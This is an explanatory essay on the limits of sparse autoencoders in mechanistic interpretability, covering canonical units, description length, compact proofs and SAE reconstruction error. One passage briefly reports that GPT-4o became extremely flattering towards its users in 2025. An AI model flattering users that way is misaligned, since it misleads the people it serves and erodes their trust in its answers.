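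Even when every feature is a direction, the features a network uses need not add up to its activation. Suppose a network stores two quantities in the activation (2, 1), and later layers read the first quantity, the second, and their sum. These readings, along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), are 2, 1 and 3. Multiplying each direction by its reading and adding the results gives (5, 4), not (2, 1). An SAE has to find entries whose weighted sum is the activation, so it may leave out a quantity that the network uses.

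Some features may also have no meaning outside the computation. A variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step has a clear function, but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Researchers often label an SAE entry by reading the texts that activate it most, which could make such a counter look like nonsense. These labels can also be too narrow. When Smith studied how small models handle relative clauses, some entries seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the texts that activated them most suggested something more specific.

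Smith's deeper objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can have knowledge without storing it as a separate item. A chess program might follow the rule for moving knights because many small habits together produce legal moves, with no part that represents the rule. Similarly, AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, may prefer one move to another because it searched through many continuations, and there may be no place in the program where a researcher could read off that reason. A model also cannot explicitly represent every step of its computation. If it recognises Arabic by activating an "Arabic" feature, researchers still have to explain how it computes that feature.

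In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong. He also thought the field had largely moved away from it and now used SAEs more as approximate tools for exploration than to find a model's true variables. That makes his argument less urgent as a criticism of current researchers, but it still applies to earlier findings that rest on the strong version.

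### Dictionaries of different sizes

If SAEs uncovered the parts a network is built from, larger and larger SAEs should eventually find the same parts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

Their first experiment moved entries between SAEs. They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, and two for the larger model Gemma 2 2B. Inserting an entry from a larger SAE into a smaller one sometimes improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller SAE had been missing that information. In other cases it made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE already had the information and now counted it twice.

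Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted the entries by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For GPT-2, they classed an entry as new if its similarity to every entry in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Compared with the smallest SAE, 657 of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest were new. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smallest SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smallest SAE also reconstructed activations especially badly when the "make sure" entry was active.

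Missing entries alone would not be a serious problem, since one could train a larger SAE. But larger SAEs also merge features that the network represents separately. In Smith's example, a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. Six entries are enough to describe any coloured shape, but a larger SAE may learn nine, one for each combination.

The training loss favours the nine combinations, even though the network has six features. Let "blue" and "square" be perpendicular directions of length one, and let the activation for a blue square be their sum. The six-entry dictionary needs two active entries to rebuild it, each with weight 1. The nine-entry dictionary needs only its "blue square" entry, with a weight of √2, or about 1.41. A penalty of λ per active entry adds 2λ to the loss in the first case and λ in the second. A penalty of λ times the sum of the weights adds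 2λ and about 1.41λ. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so the mistake would show up only on a combination missing from the SAE's training data.

Leask and colleagues looked for merged entries by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions in the first SAE's dictionary. The meta-SAE was trained to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE from about four of its own 2,304 entries. An entry for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words that begin with a capital E, among others. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right original entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE's directions also resembled those of a small SAE trained directly on the network's activations.

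These results are strong evidence that the list of parts depends on dictionary size, but weaker evidence about what the network's real parts are. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and because it is itself an SAE, it would have returned a sparse sum whatever the real parts were. The cut-off of 0.7 is also rough. An entry that merges four perpendicular directions equally has a similarity of 0.5 to each, so it would count as new even if the smaller SAE had all four. Leask and colleagues studied only two models and did not include the largest SAEs. They leave open whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

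### One image, two networks

Critics can also point to a case where a neat account fits everything a network does and is still wrong about how it works. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns that pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces an image of its complete behaviour. Plotting the activity of any neuron inside the network at every pixel produces an image of that neuron's behaviour too.

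The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Users chose from 15 images at a time, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that generated their choices, occasionally adding neurons and connections. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull's network into a standard layered form without changing what it computes. They then produced an identical-looking skull by training the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the first one with stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error.

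Inside the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network has irregular patterns and becomes symmetric only at the output. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights in the evolved network, some changed the width of the mouth or made the skull wink. Varying single weights in the trained network distorted the image in meaningless ways.

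A neural network's internal representation can be orderly, which is called a unified factored representation, or disorderly, which is called a fractured entangled representation. In a fractured representation, separate parts of the network handle what is really one concept. In an entangled one, things that should be independent affect each other. The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that conventional training towards a fixed goal tends to produce representations that are both fractured and entangled.

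The explanation "the network computes one side of the skull and reuses it for the other" is short, unifies the two halves of the image, and predicts every pair of matching pixels. It is roughly true of the evolved network and false of the trained one. Because both networks produce the same outputs, no measurement of those outputs could distinguish them. An explanation that unifies a network's behaviour is therefore not enough to show that the network itself is unified.

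The comparison has limits, several of which Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. It concerns small networks that each draw one image, and the paper examines only two other Picbreeder images in depth. Training put little pressure on the network to learn symmetry, because it never had to draw a second skull. Training on many skulls might have led it to represent the two sides together, but the paper leaves that experiment to future work. The evolved networks were also unusual. As *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) points out, Picbreeder favours networks in which small changes produce variations that people find appealing, so its users were in effect selecting for orderly internal structure.

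Kumar and colleagues also found the same contrast when they changed weights in random combinations. This test doesn't depend on the choice of directions, so it helps address the objection that the trained network might be orderly when described along different ones. Their evidence about language models is much thinner. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as clear evidence of separate mechanisms, but a single adding mechanism could fail in the same way if it received less reliable numbers in one context. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake.

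The hypothesis also complicates the link between simplicity and good organisation. Kumar and colleagues note that the shortest encoding of one skull might have no separate control for the jaw, because the jaw never moves. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) nevertheless proposes a training method that encourages compressible representations, on the grounds that regular representations are more likely to be compressible. If the method works widely, the reliability of a neat explanation will depend partly on how developers trained the network.

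### Does an imposed form make a finding false?

A finding can be true even if the method made it neat. Fitting a straight line to a set of points always returns a straight line, and sometimes that line is right. But because the method always returns a line, getting one is not evidence that the trend is straight.

An example with invented probabilities shows the difference. Suppose an SAE would yield mostly nameable entries 95% of the time if a network were built from such parts, and 90% of the time if it weren't. A researcher who starts at even odds that the network is built this way should move only to about 51% after seeing nameable entries. Suppose also that pushing activations along an entry changes the output as its label predicts 80% of the time if the network is built this way, and 20% of the time if it isn't. A success on that test would move the same researcher from even odds to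 80%. The argument from method supports tests of this second kind, such as controls on random networks and predictions about new data.

A method that imposes a form on its explanations doesn't always hide what fails to fit that form. Leask and colleagues describe earlier work in which a cluster of SAE entries for weekdays traced out a cycle, so a tool that returns single directions helped to reveal a structure that no single direction contains. Kumar and colleagues found disorder in the trained skull network just by looking at its neurons. Williams and colleagues reject the idea that a network must have one true decomposition. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding, and different purposes may call for different decompositions. This view makes the result about dictionary sizes much less damaging, but it also gives up the claim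 that an SAE has found *the* parts of the network.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to the broader pessimism about interpretability by arguing that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Biologists, Potts adds, have not given up on living things. Potts is right that these properties of networks make experiments easy, since researchers can record every activation and repeat any run exactly. But the same properties don't show that a short explanation exists. A table of a million random digits is also closed and deterministic, yet no description of it is much shorter than the table itself.

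Potts's examples do count against the claim that interpretability has produced almost nothing. For instance, he credits the discovery of induction heads with helping researchers design better state space models, an alternative to the transformer. But he concedes that he has no comparable success in safety. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or fix it.

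Researchers can also defend neat explanations while accepting that most specific accounts of a network are wrong. A researcher asked whether a network works in one particular way or in some other way should nearly always bet on "some other way", because it covers so many more possibilities. But only a specific account predicts which ablation will break a behaviour, and if the prediction fails, the researcher learns where the account goes wrong. Critics who say only that the truth is messier are therefore probably right, but they haven't proposed anything researchers can test.

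Supporters of this defence add that a prediction becomes more credible when several different explanations lead to it. That holds only if the explanations could fail independently. Five explanations that all assume linear features could all be wrong because of that assumption.

The harm a wrong account does also depends on how it is used. Smith contrasts searching for examples of worrying behaviour with trying to give exhaustive guarantees. Finding one direction that controls whether a model refuses requests is useful even if most of the model works in some other way. But a plan to list every feature and declare the model safe because none of them looks dangerous works only if the strong hypothesis is true.

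## The case for counting simplicity and misfit on one scale

Researchers who trust simple explanations can dismiss almost any exception as noise, while those who distrust them can cite almost any exception as a sign of a different mechanism, so neither attitude settles how much a few exceptions should count. A third position is to measure the explanation and its misfit in the same unit, bits, and add them up. A shorter explanation is then better only if it saves more bits than it adds to the description of what it gets wrong. Statisticians call this the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978.

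### Paying for the exceptions

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) explains the principle with a sender and a receiver. Both have the inputs, but only the sender has the answers. In a two-part code, the sender first transmits a rule for predicting the answers and then whatever the receiver needs to correct the rule's mistakes. The best rule is the one that gives the shortest total message.

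Suppose a network answers yes or no to 1,000 prompts, and researchers have two rules for predicting its answers. The short rule takes 20 bits to state and is wrong on 50 prompts. The long rule takes 120 bits and is wrong on five. Since every answer is yes or no, a receiver who knows which prompts a rule gets wrong can correct its predictions. If the receiver already knows how many errors there are, the sender only has to identify the prompts. For the short rule, there are about 10⁸⁵ possible sets of 50 prompts, so identifying the right one takes 282 bits.

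| Prompts | Rule | Exceptions | Bits for the rule | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Short | 50 | 20 | 282 | 302 |
| 1,000 | Long | 5 | 120 | 43 | 163 |
| 100 | Short | 5 | 20 | 26 | 46 |
| 100 | Long | 1 | 120 | 7 | 127 |

The long rule needs fewer total bits with 1,000 prompts and the short rule needs fewer with 100, because the sender transmits the rule only once but must transmit every exception. If the short rule is wrong 5% of the time and the long rule 0.5%, the long rule needs fewer bits once there are a little over 400 prompts. With only 100 prompts, the long rule takes more bits than using no rule, since the sender could transmit the 100 answers themselves in 100 bits. These totals treat the number of exceptions as known. Sending that number would add at most about 10 bits to each total, and the same amount for both rules, so it would not affect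 the comparison.

The dialect feature, which explains British or American spelling by one cause, took 8,192 bits to state, while the ten separate neurons took 100 in total. Suppose 5% of documents mix the two spellings. The dialect feature still saves about 8.3 bits per document, even counting the bits needed to list the mixed documents and record the spelling of all ten words in each. These savings make up for its extra length after about 980 documents. With fewer documents, the ten neurons give the shorter total, although the dialect feature is the more unified explanation.

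Shaw and colleagues point out that this sum also has a Bayesian reading. Each bit in a rule halves its prior probability, so a 20-bit rule starts at about one in a million, and each bit of corrections halves the probability of the data under the rule. The rule with the shortest total is therefore the most probable one given the data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define "hard to vary" with a score of log-accuracy minus complexity, and the sum is that score with the sign reversed and complexity measured in bits. The third position therefore still prefers simpler rules, but it accepts an extra bit in the rule if that bit makes the data at least twice as probable.

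### When a residual is noise

The two-part code also gives a working definition of noise. A residual is noise if no further description would shorten it by more bits than the description adds. In the example with 1,000 prompts, adding 100 bits to the short rule removes 45 of its 50 exceptions and shortens the list of exceptions from 282 bits to 43, so those 45 were not noise. The last five are noise unless a clause shorter than 43 bits explains them.

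Whether a longer description is justified depends partly on how much data there is. With 100 prompts, the short rule's five exceptions take only 26 bits to list, so no 100-bit clause could shorten the total description. Researchers would be right to treat those exceptions as noise for now and to change their minds after 900 more prompts.

Whether researchers judge a residual to be noise also depends on which descriptions they can find. No procedure can find the shortest description of arbitrary data, because no program can always tell whether another program will ever finish. The digits of pi look random to standard statistical tests, yet a short program generates them. Researchers can prove that a residual is not noise by finding a shorter description of it, but a failed search proves very little. The size of a residual doesn't settle the question either, since a small one can be highly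 structured and a large one can be noise.

The number of bits needed to list exceptions doesn't depend on how much they matter. Listing five prompts on which a model helps to plan an attack takes 43 bits, the same as listing five on which it misspells a word. An account of 95% of a model's responses could therefore still miss the dangerous 5%, as Hendrycks and Hiscott worry. Researchers could collect many more of the dangerous cases, until stating a rule that explains them takes fewer bits than listing them, but they would have to decide for themselves that these cases deserve the effort.

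### Description length in place of sparsity

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this accounting to SAEs. The sender transmits each activation as a list of active dictionary entries and their strengths, and transmits the dictionary once. If L0 entries are active out of a dictionary of D, and each strength takes B bits, an activation costs at most about

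L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits.

One published SAE for GPT-2 has about 65 active entries out of 25,000. Identifying those entries and giving each one's strength in 7 bits takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 raw numbers at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens would need only one active entry. Ayonrinde and colleagues put this at 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006. They seem to have multiplied the bits that identify the entry by the bits for its strength instead of adding them. The SAE still gives the shortest description, though by a much smaller margin. A better reason to reject the giant dictionary is the length of the dictionary itself, which the formula leaves out. It has more entries than any dataset has tokens, so describing it would take more bits than using it could save.

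Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance while the other two codes lose nothing. If the missing 7% were unstructured and spread evenly over the 768 dimensions, sending it at the same precision would take roughly 3,900 bits. The SAE's total would then be about 5,300 bits, hardly less than the raw activations. Most of the saving comes from accepting this much misfit. Ayonrinde and colleagues do so openly. They first set a tolerance, either for the reconstruction error or for the damage to the model's predictions, and then look for the SAE with the shortest description that stays within it, counting no bits for the misfit that remains.

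Description length does change which dictionaries look best. A sparsity penalty can favour a separate entry for "blue square" even when the network represents blue and square separately. Suppose each property is present in 10% of inputs. One dictionary has an entry for each property. A second has three entries, one for blue alone, one for square alone and one for both together. Counting each entry's cost as the entropy of whether it is active, as Ayonrinde and colleagues do, gives:

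| Inputs that are both blue and square | L0, two entries | L0, three entries | Bits, two entries | Bits, three entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (unrelated properties) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% (strongly related) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The combined entry improves sparsity in both rows, but it shortens the description only when the properties occur together often enough. Researchers can therefore use description length to judge feature splitting, in which larger dictionaries divide one feature into many. Some of these divisions draw a new distinction, while others, such as dozens of entries for the letter P in different contexts, waste space.

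The formula also limits the size of the dictionary. Going from 16,384 entries to 16 million raises the number of bits needed to describe each active entry from 21 to 31, so the larger dictionary is worthwhile only if it cuts the number of active entries by about a third. In ordinary SAE training, the researcher chooses the penalty λ for each active entry. Here the dictionary's size and the precision of the numbers determine the penalty, and the researcher chooses only the tolerance.

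Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs of different widths that all had the same reconstruction error. The narrow SAEs learned small fragments that could belong to almost any digit, while the very wide ones learned near-copies of whole digits. The SAE that gave the shortest description had an intermediate width, and its features looked like pen strokes.

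Minimising description length can also favour structures that minimising L0, the number of active entries, would not. Suppose half of all inputs mention an animal, and half of those animals are birds. An SAE that minimises L0 would learn separate entries for "bird" and "animal other than a bird". On average, 0.5 entries would be active, and describing them would take 1.62 bits. A dictionary that first records whether there is an animal and, if there is, whether it is a bird has 0.75 active entries on average but needs only 1.5 bits.

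People cannot always read the shortest code; a zip file is one example. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require independent additivity, which means that one can understand each entry separately and combine the results. They use description length only to choose among SAEs already trained in the usual way, and they leave training an SAE to minimise it directly for future work.

### Features with more than one dimension

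An SAE with a separate entry for each day of the week loses the order of the days. Alternatively, a single unit of the dictionary can span several dimensions and so represent the whole circle of days. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, June 2026) compared the two approaches by description length. Its block-sparse featurizers group the dictionary into blocks of b directions. For each activation, the featurizer selects a few blocks and can use any mixture of the directions inside them. With b = 1, each block is a single direction, as in an SAE.

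Fel and colleagues add up the description lengths of four things: which blocks are active, the numbers inside them, the residual, and the dictionary, whose length is spread over all the tokens it serves. They describe the residual only to within a tolerance, which they based on practical tasks. To find it, they gradually degraded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, and checked how well simple probes could still use them. Classification and segmentation hardly suffered until about 20% of the variance was gone, while depth estimation tolerated a loss of only about 10%.

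Larger blocks reduce the number of bits needed to specify what is active. Identifying 8 active blocks out of 4,096 takes 81 bits. If each block has three directions, identifying the same number of active directions in an SAE means specifying 24 entries out of 12,288, which takes 247 bits. Larger blocks also leave a smaller residual, but each active block needs more numbers to describe it, so at some size the total number of bits starts to rise.

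At the 20% tolerance, the total was lowest with blocks of two to four dimensions. Fel and colleagues found this at every dictionary width and sparsity they tried with the variant whose directions within a block are perpendicular. Blocks that could use up to 16 dimensions used only about three on average. These results count against the assumption that features are generally one-dimensional, since single directions had a higher total on the same scale.

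It is less clear how strongly this result counts. It comes from the last layer of one vision model. In another variant, with fewer constraints on the dictionary, the best size was between one and three, so single directions sometimes did best. An average size of three could also come from many one-dimensional features and some much larger ones.

Earlier researchers had found neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that each detect curves in a narrow range of orientations, and later work with SAEs filled in many of the gaps between them. Fel and colleagues also found one block that covers all the orientations and represents them as positions on a loop. On this account, the earlier curve detectors were parts of a single feature, even though each had a sensible name.

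### Turning an explanation into a proof

Compact proofs account for simplicity and misfit differently. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. A good explanation should make the proof much shorter than a check of every input. Whatever the explanation fails to cover lowers the accuracy the proof can guarantee.

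Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. The explanation is that the head attends much more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it.

A proof consists of a general argument and a calculation. The argument establishes that the calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design. The calculation takes one network's weights and returns the guaranteed accuracy. A verifier checks the argument and then reruns the calculation. Because the argument is short, Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the amount of arithmetic in the calculation. In a proof of medium length, the verifier goes through these steps:

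1. Split the network into three paths. One determines where the head attends, another determines what it copies, and the third carries the last number straight to the output.
2. Replace the 16.8 million possible inputs with a much smaller set of test sequences. Each contains at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.
3. For each test sequence, assume that the numbers come in the most harmful order, and check whether the network still gives the right answer.
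4. Count an input as correct only if the network passes every test sequence made from that input's numbers with the same largest and last number. The general argument shows that the network must then be right on the input itself.
5. Divide the number of inputs counted as correct by the total.

This proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy with about four million times less arithmetic than checking every input. It uses the division into paths but little of the explanation, while shorter proofs rely on the explanation more. The head pays little attention to numbers far below the largest, so the verifier can treat them as one group and assume the worst about what the head copies from them. Attention also depends almost entirely on a number's size, so the verifier can replace the table of attention scores with its strongest component, which is about 620 times as large as the next, and put an upper limit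 on the error.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use test sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify attention, with a cheap limit on the error | 2 million | 31.6% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because the verifier sets everything unexplained to the values that would do the most damage, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation. Unlike an ordinary ablation, a pessimal ablation can't make an explanation look better than it is, so the guarantee holds even if the researchers have misunderstood the network.

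The guarantee can also be used to grade the explanation. Among proofs of the same kind and length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose attention scores were closer to a single component, which the explanation fits best. Researchers have since used compact proofs on networks that learn group multiplication, where published explanations conflict. The method also works with more inputs. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 10²¹ times the computation used to train GPT-3, but the test-sequence proof guaranteed 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes.

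Compact proofs give two numbers, the amount of arithmetic and the guaranteed accuracy, but no way to convert one into the other, so they do not quite put simplicity and misfit on one scale. Grouping the small numbers makes the proof about 16 times shorter but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 percentage points, and the method does not determine whether that is an improvement overall.

A more serious difficulty is that small errors add up. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. Replacing the table with its strongest component causes little error. Simplifying each matrix separately would take even less computation, but the verifier would have to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but up to 100 in the worst case. For the attention scores, the resulting limit on the error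 is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guarantees nothing useful.

A two-part code can list a structureless residual, adding only the bits needed to record it. A proof, however, must either calculate the residual in full, which makes the proof long, or assume the worst about it, which makes the guarantee weak. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer, and suggest that researchers may have to accept arguments about typical errors instead of strict guarantees. If so, proofs will be difficult in larger networks largely because of the part of the residual that is noise.

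### Description of what?

SAEs, block-sparse featurizers and compact proofs all reward short descriptions, but of different things. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an open problem for the whole approach. A researcher could look for a short description of a network's activations, its parameters, or the computation that turns inputs into outputs, and these descriptions need not agree.

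Which of two networks is simpler can depend on whether one describes their parameters or the steps they take to reach an answer. Suppose two networks multiply whole numbers from 1 to 100. One stores all 10,000 products, so its parameters need a long description, but it looks up each answer in a single step. The other uses a small set of weights to carry out long multiplication, so its parameters have a short description, but each answer takes many steps.

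A further problem with describing activations is that they reflect the data as well as the network. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained the SAEs directly on images of handwritten digits, so the pen strokes emerged without any network to explain. Those strokes describe handwriting compactly, and an SAE trained on a network's activations might likewise capture regularities of the text that the network does not use.

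One reply is to describe the network's parameters. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that training encodes a network's mechanisms in its parameters, so the parameters are the natural place to look for them. Their method splits the weights into simple components that add up to the original weights, chosen so that each input needs as few of them as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues, who develop this method further, add that such components stay within the network's own architecture, whereas a substitute network may learn a different internal structure.

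They also concede that a short description of the parameters used on an input is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, and that nobody has a general measure of how simple a component's computation is. The proxy would fail badly if someone invented a separate component for each training input just to reproduce its correct output. Each input would then need only one component, but together the components would be a lookup table with no connection to how the network works. Excluding such cases requires a causal test as well as a count of bits.

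Compact proofs are closer to a description of the computation, because their length is the amount of arithmetic needed to establish what the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider them promising because they take many explanatory virtues into account. But the proofs about networks that find the largest number concern only each network's accuracy. Two networks that compute the right answer in different ways could have equally good proofs if both methods are easy to check.

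A related complaint is that the choice of code is arbitrary. In reply, Shaw and colleagues prove that universal two-part codes exist. Whatever the data, the best total under a universal code is at most a constant above the best total under any other two-part code. Shaw and colleagues also construct codes for transformers that approach this ideal as the transformers grow. But the constant still matters for short explanations, as it does with Kolmogorov complexity. The result also concerns the function a network computes, not how the network computes it, so it can't distinguish between the two networks that draw the same skull. The solutions such a code favours can also be hard to find. In one experiment, a code of this kind favoured a simple solution that Shaw and colleagues had built by hand, but standard training from random weights didn't find such a solution.

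The remaining reply is that the level of detail should depend on the purpose. Bushnaq and colleagues discuss circuits that seem inactive on an input but could still change the output if someone disabled a very particular combination of other parts. A description that omits these circuits is not completely faithful, but it is much shorter and predicts almost every case anyone is likely to care about. They suggest that future methods could offer a range of descriptions of the same network, from a short one with only the most important components to a long one that recovers its full performance. Someone who wants to edit one behaviour could then accept a larger residual than someone who has to rule out a rare failure, and both would know how many bits they saved by leaving it out.

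## Is the error of sparse autoencoders noise or structure?

A better explanation is possible if the residual has structure, but researchers lose little by ignoring noise. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) make the residual unusually easy to study because researchers can analyse the error vector, e = x − x̂, directly.

Wider SAEs have smaller errors, but the improvement may have a limit. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues found, as Engels and colleagues report, that the curve that best fitted their SAEs' errors was a power law plus a constant:

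error(N) = c + k × N^(−a)

N is the number of dictionary entries, k and a describe how the error falls, and c is a floor that remains however large the dictionary gets. Suppose an SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, of which 10 percentage points are the floor, and the other 20 halve each time the dictionary grows tenfold. Three such increases bring the unexplained share down to 20%, then 15%, then 12.5%, and further increases bring it closer to 10% but never below.

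Gao and colleagues suspected that the floor on the error comes from parts of the activation with a denser structure than an SAE's features, such as Gaussian noise. Noise would produce a floor, because a few features can't reconstruct random values spread over every dimension. But meaningful information that the network spreads over many dimensions would produce one too.

### Predicting the error from the activation

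In October 2024, Engels and colleagues made the error itself their subject. They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 (the 2B and 9B models) and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through the models. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations, of which they used 150,000 to fit linear probes and the other 97,000 to test them. One probe predicts the size of the error and the other predicts the error vector:

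- size: choose the vector a that minimises the sum of (a·x − ‖e‖²)²
- vector: choose the matrix B that minimises the sum of ‖Bx − e‖²

They scored each probe by R², the share of the variance it predicts on the test activations. R² was 70–95% for the size (norm) of the error and 15–72% for the error vector. The abstract gives "about half" for the vector and over 90% for the norm, which is near the top of the norm's range. The paper also reports low values in the first few layers and a steep drop in the last few, so 70% is too high a minimum for some layers.

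Simpler explanations don't account for these results. Token identity, activation length, the number of active entries and the model's loss all predicted the size of the error much less accurately, except that token identity did better in the first few layers. The SAEs' reconstructions were about 10% too short. If B had corrected only this, its predictions would have pointed in almost the same direction as x, but their cosine similarity to x was only about 0.5.

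Engels and colleagues suggest that much of the error consists of features the SAE has not yet learned. Suppose the dictionary lacks two features, one that always has strength 2 when present and one that always has strength 3, with directions perpendicular to each other and to everything else. Let the probe a be twice the first direction plus three times the second. If an activation x contains only the first of these features, a·x and the squared error are both 4. If it contains both features, each value is 13. The probe therefore predicts the squared error exactly in every case.

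The prediction is approximate when strengths vary. For strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, Engels and colleagues give a correlation of 0.73, but their formula gives 0.90. The formula's result corresponds to an R² of 82%, well within the range they measured.

SAEs do miss features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an earlier finding that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million entries had features for only about 60% of them.

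### Why predictable error may still be noise

Two small examples show that linear predictability is not a reliable way to separate structure from noise in the error.

Suppose an activation has ten dimensions, and the network fills the tenth with a random number. An SAE reconstructs the first nine perfectly and outputs zero for the tenth, so its error is pure noise. But a linear probe that copies the tenth dimension of the activation and erases the others predicts the error with an R² of 100%, because its input already contains the noise. This prediction saves no bits, since a receiver who has only the SAE's list of active entries doesn't have the activation and can't use the probe.

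Suppose the activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and an SAE with four entries, pointing right, up, left and down, uses only the nearest one for each activation. It leaves about 18% of the variance unexplained. An activation's angle determines its error exactly, so the error isn't random. Yet it fails both of the tests that noise can pass, because the best linear map predicts only 18% of the error's variance and a linear probe can't predict its size at all.

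Engels and colleagues allow for this in their own account, which divides the error into three parts:

error = missing features + dense part + introduced error

The dense part is anything in the activation that a sparse sum can't capture, including noise. The introduced error comes from the SAE itself, for example when it gives a feature the wrong strength, so any pattern in this error comes from the SAE, not the network.

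To see where each part ends up, they used an SAE's reconstructions as imitation activations, so that they knew the true features. They hid some dictionary entries and added Gaussian noise. Noise in the imitation activations raised the estimate of the linear error that a wider dictionary could not remove (a correlation of 0.98), but had little effect on the nonlinear error (0.14). Noise in the reconstructions, which imitates error introduced by the SAE, mostly raised the nonlinear error (0.90). The linear part can therefore contain both missing features and noise, while the nonlinear part may be mostly error introduced by the SAE. The method did not work as expected on imitation activations made from random directions, so its success depends on how closely the imitation resembles real activations.

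### The part that stays when the dictionary grows

To measure the error that B doesn't predict, Engels and colleagues added the predicted error, Bx, to the reconstruction, x̂, and calculated the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by the sum. They call this the nonlinear FVU. If an SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained and B predicts half of that variance, the nonlinear FVU is 10%.

In a middle layer of each Gemma model, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, as long as the average number of active entries stayed the same. Nearly all the improvement came from the linear part. In other layers the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat, but there were fewer SAEs to compare. Allowing more active entries also reduced it. Larger SAEs mostly did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones, and on a sample of tokens the nonlinear error barely changed with dictionary size.

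Several experiments then compared the linear and nonlinear parts. In one, Engels and colleagues chose an SAE whose error divided about equally between the two, and trained a new SAE on each part. The FVU was about 0.54 for the linear part and about 0.59 for the nonlinear part. The linear SAE's entries also scored about 5 percentage points higher on interpretability, as judged by a language model. These differences are in the expected direction but small. Both new SAEs left more than half of their data unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear part still captured 41%. An SAE can capture some of any random vector, because a few of its thousands of entries will happen to point roughly the right way, so neither result means much without a comparison with matched noise.

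Another experiment tested whether the model uses the missing information. Engels and colleagues replaced an activation with its reconstruction, added back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error, and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more from the linear part, so both parts probably affect the model's output. But if the SAE introduced the nonlinear part, adding it back only corrects the SAE's own mistakes, which would also restore performance.

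They tested whether the nonlinear error comes mainly from a weak encoder by using gradient pursuit, which searches the fixed dictionary for a better combination of the same number of entries for each activation. This reduced the total FVU by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. The result is evidence against a weak encoder as the main cause, but it is not decisive, because gradient pursuit is a greedy search and may miss the best combination. The error could also arise because the dictionary's directions are slightly wrong, or because the activations have a shape that no short sum of directions fits. In the circle example, the SAE already picks the best of its four entries, so a better encoder would not help.

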